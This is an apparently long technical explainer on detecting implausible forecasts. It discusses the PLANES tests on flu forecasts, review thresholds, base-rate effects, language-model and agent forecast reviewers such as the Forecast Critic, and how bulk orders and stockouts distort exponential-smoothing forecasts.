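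The trend test joins the observed and forecast values into one series, takes the change from each week to the next, and looks for a point where the pattern of changes shifts. It tests whether a shift is significant by comparing the data with random reorderings of them. It needs at least four observed values for every forecast value. In the example that doubles each week, the test flags the forecast at the default significance level of 0.1 but not at 0.001. The published paper wrongly describes a higher level as less sensitive. The test can also miss a collapse. In another example, admissions climb to 211 and a mock forecast drops to 40 the following week, but the test does not flag it.

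For the shape test, the software labels each weekly change an increase if it is more than one standard deviation above the average change, a decrease if it is more than one below, and stable otherwise. A four-week forecast becomes a string of labels, and the test looks for the same string in the baseline. Dynamic time warping, a slower alternative, measures how closely two curves match after stretching them along the time axis. It catches more unusual shapes but raises slightly more false alarms.

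### The flu trial

Nagraj and colleagues tried the tests on forecasts of US flu hospital admissions from the 2022–23 season of FluSight, a forecasting challenge. They took 120,539 forecasts from 32 models and combined the horizons into 29,488 forecasts, one per model, location and week. The tests used only the history available at the time of each forecast. The researchers then compared the number of flags with the weighted interval score, an error measure that rises when prediction intervals are wide and when the outcome falls outside them.

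About 40% of the combined forecasts (11,738) had no flag, and another 40% (11,750) had one. The remaining 6,000 had between two and five. Forecasts with one flag had about the same median error as forecasts with none. From two flags upward, the median error rose with each additional flag, and the correlation between the number of flags and error in this group was 0.267.

The correlation is weak. Its square is 0.07, so the number of flags accounts for about 7% of the variation in error among these forecasts. It is highly statistically significant, but with 6,000 forecasts a much weaker correlation would be too. Part of it may not reflect forecast quality. The error score is measured in admissions, so it tends to be larger in populous states and in the busiest weeks, and busy weeks also bring the steep changes that trigger several of the tests. Nagraj and colleagues report a single correlation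 across all states and weeks, which does not separate this effect from differences in forecast quality.

The taper and shape checks raised the most flags, and the difference and zero checks raised the fewest. If many of the single flags came from taper and shape, that would help explain why one flag meant so little. A slightly narrowing interval is a technical flaw that doesn't necessarily make the central forecast worse. Difference and zero flags may have been rare because few models produced sudden swings, or because the baselines contained steps so large that the swings passed.

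The score also depends on which tests the user chooses. Across sets of five tests, the share of forecasts with at least two flags ranged from 6% to 19%. The following season, the team still set aside any of its own submissions with at least two flags for a person to inspect, and sometimes withdrew them.

### The tests on forecasts A and B

Suppose the spare part's largest week-to-week change in three years of ordinary sales was 15 units. Forecast A, made just after the bulk order of 500, is 300, with a prediction interval of 200 to 400. Forecast B, made after four weeks of recorded zeros, is 6, with an interval of 0 to 20. In both situations a sound forecast would be about 100, with an interval of 80 to 120.

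The difference and cover tests are simple enough to work out by hand. The table compares their results for two baselines. One contains the sales records as they stand, and in the other a planner has replaced the bulk order and the stockout zeros with 100, the usual demand.

| Forecast for next week | Difference, raw records | Cover, raw records | Difference, cleaned | Cover, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
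| A: 300 after the bulk order | Pass (step 200, limit 400) | Flag | Flag (step 200, limit 15) | Flag |
| Sound: 100 after the bulk order | Pass (step 400, limit 400) | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| B: 6 after the stockout | Pass (step 6, limit 100) | Pass | Flag (step 94, limit 15) | Flag |
| Sound: 100 after the stockout | Pass (step 100, limit 100) | Flag | Pass | Pass |

On the raw records, the two tests do not distinguish Forecast A from the sound forecast, because both forecasts pass the difference test and fail the cover test. After the stockout, the sound forecast wrongly gets a flag and Forecast B gets none. The zero test does not catch B either, because B is not zero. It would even pass a forecast of exactly zero, because the stockout put zeros in the baseline. If rejection required two flags on these tests, all four forecasts would be accepted on the raw records. On the cleaned records,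 the same threshold rejects only A and B.

The bulk order and the stockout zeros are data quirks, meaning features of the records that do not reflect customer demand. A quirk that distorts a forecast can also stop the check from catching the error. The bulk order pulled the forecast up to 300 and also widened the permitted step from 15 units to 400. The zeros pulled Forecast B down, and the test measured the step from those same zeros.

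Both the limit and the last observation need cleaning. With a cleaned limit of 15 but an uncleaned last value of 0, Forecast B is a step of only 6 and still passes. After the bulk order, cleaning only the limit would cause the check to flag the sound forecast of 100 as a drop of 400.

### Keeping the baseline sound

PLANES warns about missing observations but leaves the user to correct unreliable ones. In their own work, Nagraj and colleagues also ran the tests on newly reported hospital admissions. If a state's figures had at least one flag, someone reviewed them before the team fitted its models. Checking the data at this stage could catch the bulk order before it affected the forecast or the limits.

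Epidemiologists who search case counts for outbreaks have struggled with the same problem for decades. Their programs estimate the expected number of cases from past weeks and raise an alarm when the current count is well above it. Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues explain in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (2023) that outbreaks in those past weeks raise the alarm threshold, which makes the program less sensitive to new ones. One older remedy is to delete the highest 15% of past values, but it is hard to know how much to delete. The widely used Farrington method keeps every week but gives very little weight to those far above expectation. This greatly reduces the effect of past outbreaks but doesn't eliminate it, especially if there were many.

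Cleaning past data too aggressively also does harm. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, a paper on sick leave, used simulations to test different thresholds for how far a past value could lie from its expected value before the program gave it less weight. Lower thresholds hardly changed the chance of detecting a real outbreak but caused more false alarms, because normal variation looks unusual against a baseline that gives ordinary bad weeks too little weight.

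Another precaution is to leave a gap between the baseline and the value being tested. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* left a 10-day gap after a 50-day baseline, and automatically filtered suspected outbreaks out of the data used for later baselines. With weekly sales, a four-week gap would have kept the recent bulk order and the stockout out of the limits, but not a bulk order from last spring.

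Automatic cleaning looks only at the size of a value, so it treats a one-off order of 500 the same as the first delivery to a large new customer. The order book can distinguish the two, and a stock record can show whether a zero means an empty shelf or no demand. The baseline should therefore consist of data that someone already knows to be sound. If a program discards all unusual values, the company may end up with limits that no longer fit its business.

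### Checking the season

Forecast C, 100 units in every week of the year, breaks no limit and contains no jump. The repeat test catches it if sales have never stayed at the same figure for many weeks in a row. But the test counts only exactly equal values, so a forecast that alternates between 100 and 101 passes, although it is just as useless for planning the busy season. So does 100.1, 100.2, 100.3 and so on, which forecasting software can easily produce if nobody rounds the results. The test also flags sound flat forecasts for items that have no season. The shape test would not help with C, because three years of sales are likely to include a run of stable weeks.

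A more direct check measures how much of the season is left:

R = seasonal amplitude of the forecast / seasonal amplitude of past years.

The part's past amplitude is 30 units. Forecast C has an amplitude of 0, so R is 0. A forecast that moves between 99 and 101 has an R of 0.03, and one that moves between 85 and 115 has an R of 0.5. A company could flag seasonal items with an R below, say, 0.5, and perhaps also those with an R above 2, whose forecasts exaggerate the season.

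Noise and data quirks distort the most obvious measure of amplitude, which is half the distance between the highest and lowest week. With the bulk order in the history, the past amplitude would be (500 − 70) / 2 = 215 instead of 30. A good forecast would then have an R of 0.14, and the check would flag it. A contaminated baseline therefore causes false alarms here, whereas it made the difference test miss bad forecasts.

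Fitting a smooth yearly curve is safer. Zareie and colleagues describe a model that Serfling used in 1963 for weekly deaths from flu and pneumonia in US cities. With a single yearly wave, the expected value in week t is

μ + αt + β sin(2πt/52) + γ cos(2πt/52),

where μ is a constant, α is the trend and the last two terms form the season. The amplitude is √(β² + γ²). The company fits the curve once to the history and once to the forecast, then divides one amplitude by the other. Over 156 weeks of history, an extra 400 units in a single week shifts the fitted amplitude by about 5 units at most, because the other 155 weeks hold the curve in place. A single wave is too simple for a product with one peak in summer and another at Christmas, for which the model needs additional sine and cosine terms.

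If the seasonal swing grows in proportion to sales, it makes more sense to divide each amplitude by its own average before comparing them. Suppose past sales of the part averaged 100 units a week and rose and fell by 30, while the forecast averages 200 and also rises and falls by 30. The ratio of the two amplitudes is 1, but the swing relative to the average has halved from 30% to 15%.

R doesn't measure timing, so a forecast with the full amplitude but its peak in the wrong half of the year still has an R of 1. R also requires a forecast that covers a whole cycle, and many systems forecast only a few weeks ahead. Comparing each week with the same week last year solves both problems. This comparison also works well for A and B soon after the quirk. If sales were about 100 in the same week last year, a forecast of 300 is an increase of 200% and a forecast of 6 is a fall of 94%, whatever happened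 last week. But a year later, the comparison is with the quirk itself, so a sound forecast of 100 looks like a fall of 80% from 500.

Percentages can mislead in this comparison. Suppose last year's sales followed the seasonal curve exactly and the company flags differences of more than 25%. Forecast C is 43% above last year in the quietest week but only 23% below it in the busiest, though it is wrong by 30 units in both. The rule would flag about 14 weeks, all in the quiet season, and none of the weeks in which the company would run short. At a threshold of 20%, it would also flag about ten peak weeks.

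### Where to set the threshold

Commercial forecasting programs have long offered such comparisons, called exception reports. In a guide for users of the program Forecast Pro, Eric Stellwagen describes a report that lists every item whose forecast for next month has changed by more than 25% since the last forecast for the same month. Users can also compare the forecast with the latest sales or with the same period last year. Lowering the threshold, for example to 10%, catches more faults, but users have more items to review and a larger share of them are false alarms.

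A hypothetical company with 10,000 items shows how steep this trade-off can be. It compares each forecast with the same week last year. Twenty forecasts have tripled for no reason, and another 20 have lost their seasonal pattern and are 30% too high this week. The other 9,960 are sound and differ from last year only through growth and chance, with a standard deviation of 15%. Reviewing a flagged forecast takes ten seconds.

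| Threshold | Tripled forecasts caught | Flattened forecasts caught | False alarms | Time to review all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 5,030 | 14 hours |
| 25% | 20 | 20 | 952 | 2.8 hours |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | 9 | 5 minutes |

If the company worries only about sudden swings, 50% is the best of the three thresholds. Flattened seasonality causes a smaller deviation in any single week, so a threshold low enough to catch it also catches hundreds of sound forecasts. This is a good reason to add a separate check for seasonality, such as R, instead of lowering the threshold for everything. The company also shouldn't set the threshold far above 50%. A threshold of 150% would still catch the tripled forecasts, but it could never flag a collapse, because a forecast cannot fall by more than 100%.

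Stellwagen advises against using one threshold for all items and recommends tighter ones for valuable items, where a missed fault costs more. The car-parts experiment in the previous section supports this, since a tenth of the items accounted for about two thirds of the profit people added.

Companies can also require several signs of trouble before raising an alarm. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues complained of many false alarms and got a much cleaner signal by combining measures, such as missing inputs together with a shift in the predictions. The two-flag threshold for PLANES has the same rationale. Combining signs works best when they are independent, because two tests that both start from the same corrupted last value can easily be wrong together.

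*Forecast accuracy measures for exception reporting using receiver operating characteristic curves* compares thresholds on past data with a type of curve already used in other fields. The curve plots the share of real exceptions caught against the share of ordinary cases flagged by mistake, for every possible threshold. A company can choose the point that suits its costs. The method requires a record of which past cases were real exceptions, and few companies keep one for their forecasts.

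### When the change is real

In that paper's case study of serious violent crime in Pittsburgh, the exceptions were real surges that managers wanted to know about in advance. The most complex model was best at forecasting these exceptions, though a simple model was best in ordinary conditions. A strict plausibility check would probably flag the complex model more often, partly because it is better at forecasting the surges.

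Epidemics produce the same conflict. The rplanes guide includes observed weekly flu admissions for California (location 06) in autumn 2022. Admissions fell to 24 in mid-September, climbed to 124 by 22 October and reached 211 a week later. The largest weekly change in the 15 weeks up to 22 October was 38, so a difference test with only those weeks as its baseline would have flagged a perfect forecast of 211, a rise of 87. With a longer baseline that includes earlier epidemic waves, the test would accept larger jumps, but it would also miss a false jump of the same size in a quiet month.

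Flags can therefore cluster at the start of a wave, when public health agencies most need the forecasts. Some of those flags will be warranted, because forecasting is harder then. The Australian COVID-19 ensemble, for instance, performed worst during the first Omicron wave. Typical PLANES scores in the flu trial also varied over the season, and the highest scores were lower late in the season, so a fixed number of flags is a stricter standard in some weeks than in others.

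Promotions and heatwaves can cause jumps in retail data, much as epidemic waves do in health data, and a calendar of planned events could help the software account for these jumps. Leest and colleagues found little of this in practice. Teams had no way to record outside events as they happened, so they asked business analysts to explain each shift. One participant said the measures the team watched "naturally go up or down". Nagraj and colleagues deliberately left the final decision on flagged forecasts to people. Automatic removal might have discarded the most accurate forecasts for California in the last week of October 2022.

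## Using language models to inspect forecast plots

A written rule catches only the fault its author had in mind, and someone has to choose its threshold. A planner looking at a sales graph can notice a wrong level, a missing seasonal pattern or an odd spike without having planned to look for it. Many language models, such as Claude and GPT, now accept images, so a company can show one of them the same graph and ask whether the forecast looks right.

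Bhan and colleagues built the Forecast Critic at Amazon to test this idea. They wanted a check that needs no hand-tuned limits for each product and can take a sentence about an upcoming promotion into account without retraining.

### From plot to verdict

Software draws the history as a black line and the forecast as a blue line. According to the model's instructions, a reasonable forecast generally follows the direction of the history and captures any seasonal pattern. The model then writes one or two sentences of explanation and labels the forecast reasonable or unreasonable. It has had no special training in judging forecasts, and it does not see the outcome.

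A plot would probably be enough to check some of the spare-part forecasts. Forecast A, 300 units after a single bulk order, is far above the ordinary weeks. Forecast C, 100 units in every week of the year, differs in shape from the history if the plot goes back far enough to show the busy season recurring. Forecast B is harder to check because someone would have to tell the language model that the shelf was empty during the four recorded weeks of zero sales. Without that information, a forecast of 6 continues the line smoothly, while the sound forecast of 100 looks like an unexplained jump.

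### The test on damaged forecasts

Bhan and colleagues used artificial data to create forecasts they knew were bad. They built each series by adding together one to four curves from a set of 14, which included sine waves, straight lines, steps and sawtooth patterns. They treated the first 80% of each series as the history and the rest, its true continuation, as a perfect forecast, which they then damaged in one of four ways.

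| Damage | What it does to the forecast | Setting in the published example |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | Moves the whole forecast up or down | Half the forecast's average |
| Changed trend | Changes the slope but keeps the starting point | Slope multiplied by −3 |
| Stretched time | Makes the cycles longer or shorter | Time axis rescaled by a factor of 3 |
| Added spikes | Raises or lowers one to three single points | Half the forecast's maximum |

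For each kind of damage, they made 334 bad forecasts and kept the 250 with the largest errors. They added 250 undamaged forecasts and showed the 500 plots to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning), Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. One human expert labelled the same plots. A further test mixed all four kinds of damage to keep raters from getting used to looking for one.

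The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of bad forecasts that receive a flag. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. A checker with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of only 0.66. Bhan and colleagues calculated F1 once for finding the unreasonable forecasts and once for finding the reasonable ones, then averaged the two in proportion to the number of forecasts in each group.

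On the mixed test, the expert scored 0.97 and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88. If the mistakes fell evenly on good and bad plots, the expert got about 15 of the 500 wrong and the model about 60. Models did best on changed trends, with scores above 0.9, and reasonably well on shifts and spikes. They did worst on stretched or compressed cycles, which the expert recognised with little trouble.

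That is a bad sign for detecting seasonal faults, but a stretched cycle still has its full rise and fall. It repeats at the wrong pace, as if the spare part's busy season came every four months. None of the four kinds of damage reduced the seasonal amplitude, so the test does not measure how often a model would catch Forecast C. A missing cycle may be easier to see than one of the wrong length.

The test was probably easier than real work for two reasons. It discarded the mildest quarter of the damaged forecasts, which removed many borderline cases. Its undamaged forecasts also continued smooth curves exactly, whereas a sound sales forecast usually varies less than past sales. A model that flags any forecast that doesn't resemble past data would do well on these curves but could still raise false alarms on real sales.

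### Promotions in the prompt

In the second test, Bhan and colleagues checked whether the models could use information that was not in the plot. They added promotions to the artificial series and gave the dates in the instructions. The right answer depended on what had happened to sales during earlier promotions.

| Sales in past promotions | Forecast for the next promotion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
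| No increase | No peak | Reasonable |
| No increase | Peak | Unreasonable |
| Increase | No peak | Unreasonable |
| Increase | Peak | Reasonable |

With 500 examples of each scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best, with an F1 of 0.836. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 0.767 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.706. Every model did worst on the third scenario, in which past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no peak.

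This weakness is costly for a retailer because a forecast that leaves out a promotion leads to empty shelves during the busiest week. The model may miss the omission because nothing in such a forecast looks odd by itself. It has to find the earlier peak, match it to the date of the next promotion and notice that the forecast has no peak there. Detecting lost seasonality requires a similar comparison. A company that keeps a promotion calendar could catch missing promotions with a written rule that compares the forecast for each promotion week with the same item's last promotion.

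### A thousand real sales forecasts

Bhan and colleagues then took 1,000 daily product series from M5, a forecasting competition based on retail sales. The forecasts came from Chronos, a time series foundation model. Such models are large, are trained on many series, and can forecast new ones without being fitted to them. Each plot showed 120 days of sales, followed by the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of a 28-day forecast.

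At first, the models called the vast majority of these forecasts unreasonable. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to count only obvious and significant mismatches, such as ignoring a strong seasonal pattern or making an extreme jump that the history did not support. The models still differed widely in how often they flagged forecasts.

| Model | Share flagged | Median error of flagged forecasts, compared with unflagged | Chance that a flagged forecast had the larger error |
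|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 74% higher | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 3% | 43% higher | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | 30% higher | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 19% higher | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39% | 17% higher | 62% |

The error measure averages the errors at nine points of the forecast's distribution and divides by actual sales, so that large and small products are comparable. The last column and the shares for the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 are calculated from the statistical test that Bhan and colleagues report, which compares every flagged forecast with every unflagged one. Flagging forecasts at random would give 50%.

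The fewer forecasts a model flagged, the worse those forecasts were, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in how suspicious a forecast had to look before they flagged it. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how many forecasts are bad. Each model also failed to flag some forecasts with very large errors.

The test shows that flags are related to accuracy, but it does not show how many implausible forecasts the models caught, because nobody had labelled which forecasts were implausible. Part of the relationship may come from the products. Items with erratic sales are hard to forecast, and their plots may also look wrong more often, even if the forecast is as good as possible.

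In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a forecast for failing to capture the volatility of past sales, and Bhan and colleagues count this flag as correct. But if the volatility was noise, a good median forecast should leave it out, and the flag is justified only if the range between the percentiles was too narrow. In another example, a single past spike led the model to expect more volatility and reject a reasonable forecast. An unusual sale can therefore cause errors with a language model, as it did with the difference test in the previous section.

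The plots also could not show a yearly pattern, because they covered only 120 days, about a third of a year. The models might have detected a missing weekly pattern, but not a flat yearly forecast for a summer product.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Half the forecasts in the artificial test were bad. In a working system, bad forecasts may be rare, which would make a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a company makes a million forecasts, of which 1% are implausible. A checker catches 90% of the implausible ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

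| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sound | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 are correct, or about 15%. Reviewing all 58,500 at ten seconds each would take more than 160 hours. On a test of 250 bad and 250 sound forecasts, the same checker would catch 225 of the bad ones and raise about 12 false alarms, so about 95% of its flags would be correct.

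The difference comes from the number of sound forecasts that can cause a false alarm. The test has one for every bad forecast, and the company has 99. If p is the share of implausible forecasts, r the share of them that the checker catches and f the share of sound forecasts it wrongly flags, then the share of correct flags is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When few forecasts are faulty (small p), the false alarm rate f affects the share of correct flags much more than the catch rate r does. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 15% to 17%. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

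F1 for the implausible forecasts falls from 0.92 on the balanced test to 0.26 in the company. The weighted F1 that Bhan and colleagues use would hide this drop. It would rise to 0.97, because 99% of its weight would go to recognising sound forecasts. A checker that never raised a flag would score even higher, at 0.985. Weighted F1 is reasonable on their balanced test, but a company should not use it on its own data.

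If 1% of forecasts are implausible, and an F1 of 0.97 means that the human expert misjudges 3% of both sound and implausible forecasts, only about a quarter of even the expert's flags would be correct. For a model that misjudges 12% of each, the figure would be about 7%. The actual rates depend on the instructions, since asking for only obvious mismatches reduces false alarms and probably also the number of bad forecasts caught.

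A company can also use simple rules, like those in the previous section, to raise the base rate before it uses the model. Suppose the rules pick out 40,000 of the million forecasts, including 8,000 of the 10,000 implausible ones. With the same error rates, the model would then flag 8,800 forecasts, 82% of them correctly, but 2,800 implausible forecasts would get through instead of 1,000. The share of correct flags would probably be lower than 82%, because the sound forecasts that the rules pick out already look unusual and the model would probably reject more than 5% of them.

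### Reading charts and reading numbers

The Forecast Critic experiments used models from 2025. Several 2026 studies test skills that a forecast reviewer needs, but they don't repeat the experiments, so they give no new detection rate.

One of these skills is reading a chart accurately. *Chartography* (2026), a test built on professional charts, found that models scoring 80% to 90% on earlier academic chart tests scored below 50% on the new one. The models usually identified the chart's subject and the relevant curve correctly. More often, they misread an exact mark or position on an axis, then reasoned soundly from the wrong value. Extra reasoning helped in some cases, but it could also build on a misreading. If the Forecast Critic's difficulty with stretched cycles has the same cause, a better explanation from the model would not fix it, because judging a cycle's length depends on reading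 where the peaks fall.

Giving the model the numbers as well as the plot may help. On one part of *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), a test of time series understanding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.69 with the numbers alone, 0.69 with a plot alone and 0.73 with both. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.71, 0.67 and 0.71 respectively. With plots alone, the newer model was slightly worse than the older one, as it had been in the Forecast Critic experiments.

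Bhan and colleagues concluded that neither larger nor newer models are reliably better at reviewing forecasts. *TSRBench* (2026), however, reports that larger models did better on most kinds of time series reasoning, though not on prediction. Reviewing a forecast involves both describing the history and judging how it should continue, so this result does not show whether a larger model is worth its cost for this task. A company would have to compare models on its own forecasts to find out.

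### Agents that run code

A language model with access to tools can calculate a seasonal amplitude instead of estimating it from a plot. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses the steps of a task, for example by writing a short program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 47 papers on such systems. In a common design, tools do the numerical work, and the language model plans and interprets it.

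*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways of giving a language model the data for multiple-choice questions about time series: the raw numbers as text, a tool for running Python code on the data, or both. The better of the two models tested, gpt-oss-120b, answered 78.0% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 65.6% on the other when it had both, compared with 65.3% and 55.6% when it had only the raw numbers.

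The benefit of code depended on the kind of pattern.

| Questions about | Raw numbers | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonality | 56.0% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Trend | 88.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Anomalies | 74.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Abrupt changes in the series | 52.0% | 44.0% | 49.5% |

Code clearly helped with seasonality, which was a weak point of the Forecast Critic, but even the best seasonal result had more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Code did not help with outliers and breaks, which are often visible in a list of numbers. This suggests that an agent should calculate the seasonal pattern but also look at the data when it checks for a sudden swing.

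The agents often trusted a calculation too much. In one example, an agent was asked how the period of a square wave changed over time. It looked only at the points where the values changed sign, found none in the second half and concluded that the wave had stopped, although the wave continued with a different pattern. In another example, syntax errors kept the code from running, and the agent guessed. A language model graded the transcripts and classified about a quarter of the answers from agents with code alone as using a suitable general approach but the wrong specific method.

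An agent reviewing forecasts could make the same kind of mistake with the ratio R from the previous section, by choosing the measure of amplitude that a single bulk order distorts. Its code would run without errors but give the wrong answer. It is safer to give the agent a tested calculation and let it decide when the result needs a closer look.

These scores come from agents that used two open-weight models and could not see plots. Rechtorík and colleagues note that commercial models are generally more capable, so a current commercial agent would probably do better. They suggest that seeing plots might prevent some of the mistakes, but they did not test this.

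### Scores instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no answer leaves a company little control over the false alarm rate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, instead had a language model score each forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it agreed with a text about the situation. The final score was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model gives 2 a probability of 70% and 4 a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. A company could flag forecasts that score below a threshold and adjust the threshold until reviewers can handle the number of flags.

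Among forecasts from Chronos, which varied a great deal, those with low scores tended to have larger errors, but high scores hardly separated good forecasts from better ones. For forecasts from TimesFM, another time series foundation model, the score had little relation to error, probably because the candidates were so similar. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the language model is better at filtering out poor forecasts than at ranking the best. This supports using it to flag bad forecasts, but they tested small models that received the forecasts as text, with long stretches reduced to a few summary figures.

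Choosing the highest-scoring forecasts was less successful. On one benchmark, choosing from more candidates made the results worse, because a larger set contains more bad forecasts that happen to score high.

### Letting the model revise the forecast

An agent that finds a fault can also propose a correction. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the travel company Trip.com. TimesFM makes the first forecast. The agent looks up holidays, retrieves sales from the same period of the previous year and checks whether the forecast already allows for the holiday. If it does, the agent is instructed to leave the forecast alone. Otherwise it may change the forecast for the affected dates, but it must record its evidence and cannot overwrite past sales or the original forecast.

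The test used daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. Before the Spring Festival of 2026, TimesFM forecast between 842 and 1,449 tickets a day for the holiday, in rescaled units. The agent found that sales on the matching days of 2025 were between 347 and 523, and put those values in the forecast. The average percentage error over the holiday fell from 263% to 33%. Prophet, a forecasting program that also received the holiday dates, had an error of 156%.

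The Forecast Critic failed most often on this kind of problem, a missing event, and the agent solved it by looking up the calendar and last year's sales. But the correction was essentially a copy of the previous year's holiday, shifted to the new dates. A simple rule could do the same, and Liao and colleagues did not compare their agent with one. The main cases also all contained holidays, so they provide little evidence of how often the agent would make a good forecast worse.

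Leaving a good forecast alone is difficult for language models too. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a model trained to revise or keep a forecast based on the accompanying text. On unfamiliar data, the model kept 23% of forecasts after the first stage of training and 17% after a second stage, which rewarded it for good results. Its accuracy improved, so many of the extra changes must have helped. But like the food manufacturer's planners, a reviewer that changes more than four in five forecasts isn't singling out the implausible ones.

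Results also depend on how useful the text is. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) argues that some artificial benchmarks exaggerate the value of language models because their text contains exactly the information needed. With real-world text, an agent that revised forecasts using code did worse than either of its two components alone. Simple averages of several models' forecasts did best.

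People and models may do better together, since they tend to miss different things. *ARFBench* (2026), from the software monitoring company Datadog, contains 750 questions about unusual patterns in data from real software incidents. The best model, GPT-5, answered 62.7% correctly. Taking the better of the model's and a human expert's answers to each question would have given 87.2%. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that someone always knows which answer is better, and a planner who disagrees with a model about next month's forecast can't know that in advance.

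## Tracing sudden jumps and collapses to quirks in the data

Forecast A predicted 300 units after a single bulk order. A planner who catches the error can type in 100 instead, but the cause remains in the software, so next week's forecast may also be wrong, and the error will return with the next bulk order. Many sudden swings start with a data quirk that the forecasting method handles as designed. Others occur even when the data are clean, so anyone repairing a forecast has to test for a quirk before blaming one.

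### One formula behind forecasts A and B

Simple exponential smoothing is the plainest version of the method behind most of the system forecasts in the adjustment studies. After each week, it updates its estimate of the level:

new level = old level + α × (observation − old level).

The smoothing weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the latest deviation goes into the new level. The new level is the forecast for every future week.

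Suppose α is 0.5 and the level is 100. A week with sales of 500 raises the level to 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300, which is Forecast A. In a stockout, each recorded zero halves the level, from 100 to 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, which rounds to Forecast B. The program works correctly in both cases, but its formula treats every record as a fair measure of demand, which the week of 500 and the stockout zeros are not.

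A smaller α makes the jump smaller but longer-lasting. With α at 0.1, the bulk order raises the forecast only to 140, but after four ordinary weeks of 100, the forecast is still 126, compared with 113 if α is 0.5. With either value, the one-week-ahead forecasts exceed ordinary demand by a total of 400 units over all later weeks. The smaller α also delays the response to a real change. If the customer takes 500 units every week from now on, the forecast after four such weeks reaches 475 with α at 0.5 but only 238 with α at 0.1.

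Many programs also estimate a trend, and each week they move it part of the way towards the latest change in the level. With a weight of 0.2 and no earlier trend, the jump of 200 becomes a trend of 0.2 × 200 = 40 units a week. One order therefore raises the forecast to 340 for next week, 460 for four weeks ahead and 2,380 for a year ahead.

The trend also distorts later forecasts. As ordinary sales bring the level back down, the trend turns negative, and the forecast reaches a low of about 88 roughly seven weeks after the bulk order. A planner investigating that low forecast may not connect it to a large sale two months earlier. After the four stockout weeks, the version with a trend forecasts −19 units. A simple rule against negative demand would catch that forecast but not Forecast B, which is 6 units.

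### How long an outlier matters

With α at 0.5, the influence of a past week halves every week. The bulk order adds 200 units to the forecast if it came last week, but only about 0.2 units if it came eleven weeks ago. Ledolter, in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found a similar pattern in ARIMA models, which forecast from past values and past errors. An outlier can distort these forecasts directly, because the model carries the extreme value forward, and indirectly, because it biases the coefficients estimated from the history. The combined effect is small unless the outlier occurs shortly before the forecast begins.

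Prediction intervals are more sensitive, because even an old outlier inflates the model's estimate of the noise. Suppose the spare part has 156 weeks of history and ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 15 units. One error of 400 units raises the estimate to about 35. An 80% interval then extends 45 units on either side of the forecast instead of 19, and a company that uses the interval to set its safety stock holds far too much stock, even though the point forecast looks fine.

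Faults that last longer than a week do more harm to the point forecast. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) examined what happens when users of ARIMA models don't correct for lasting jumps and slowly fading disturbances. Both made point forecasts considerably less accurate. How much less depended on the type of model and the distance from the forecast origin.

But removing outliers doesn't always improve forecasts. US Census Bureau researchers fitted ARIMA models to 60 monthly series for *Outliers in Time Series*, identified outliers in 44 of them and looked for outside causes. Modifying the outliers increased the average error of forecasts one to three months ahead in 13 of those 44 series. A company should therefore check whether a correction improves its forecasts before making it routine.

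### Sales that stockouts cut short

Forecast B is based on sales from a shelf that was empty for a month, but shorter stockouts are harder to notice. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning and records 100 sales, although customers wanted 200. Statisticians call such sales censored, because they show only that demand was at least as high as the recorded number.

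Wang and colleagues measured the effect with data from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer. The data cover 50,000 store-product combinations over about three months, with hourly stock status. Fewer than 2% of items were out of stock after the morning delivery, but 26% were out of stock by 8 p.m. Deeper discounts led to more stockouts, so sales records understated demand most when demand was high.

The researchers estimated what customers would have bought while each item was unavailable, then trained forecasting models on the completed series. They scored the forecasts only on periods when the item was in stock, since nobody knows the true demand at other times. The table shows the results for one model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, with two methods of filling in the missing demand. The error is relative to actual sales, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

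| Products | Training data | Error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Recorded sales | 31.75% | −7.37% |
| All | Filled in with TimesNet | 29.02% | +2.58% |
| All | Filled in with iTransformer | 29.26% | +0.57% |
| Fast sellers | Recorded sales | 27.95% | −11.46% |
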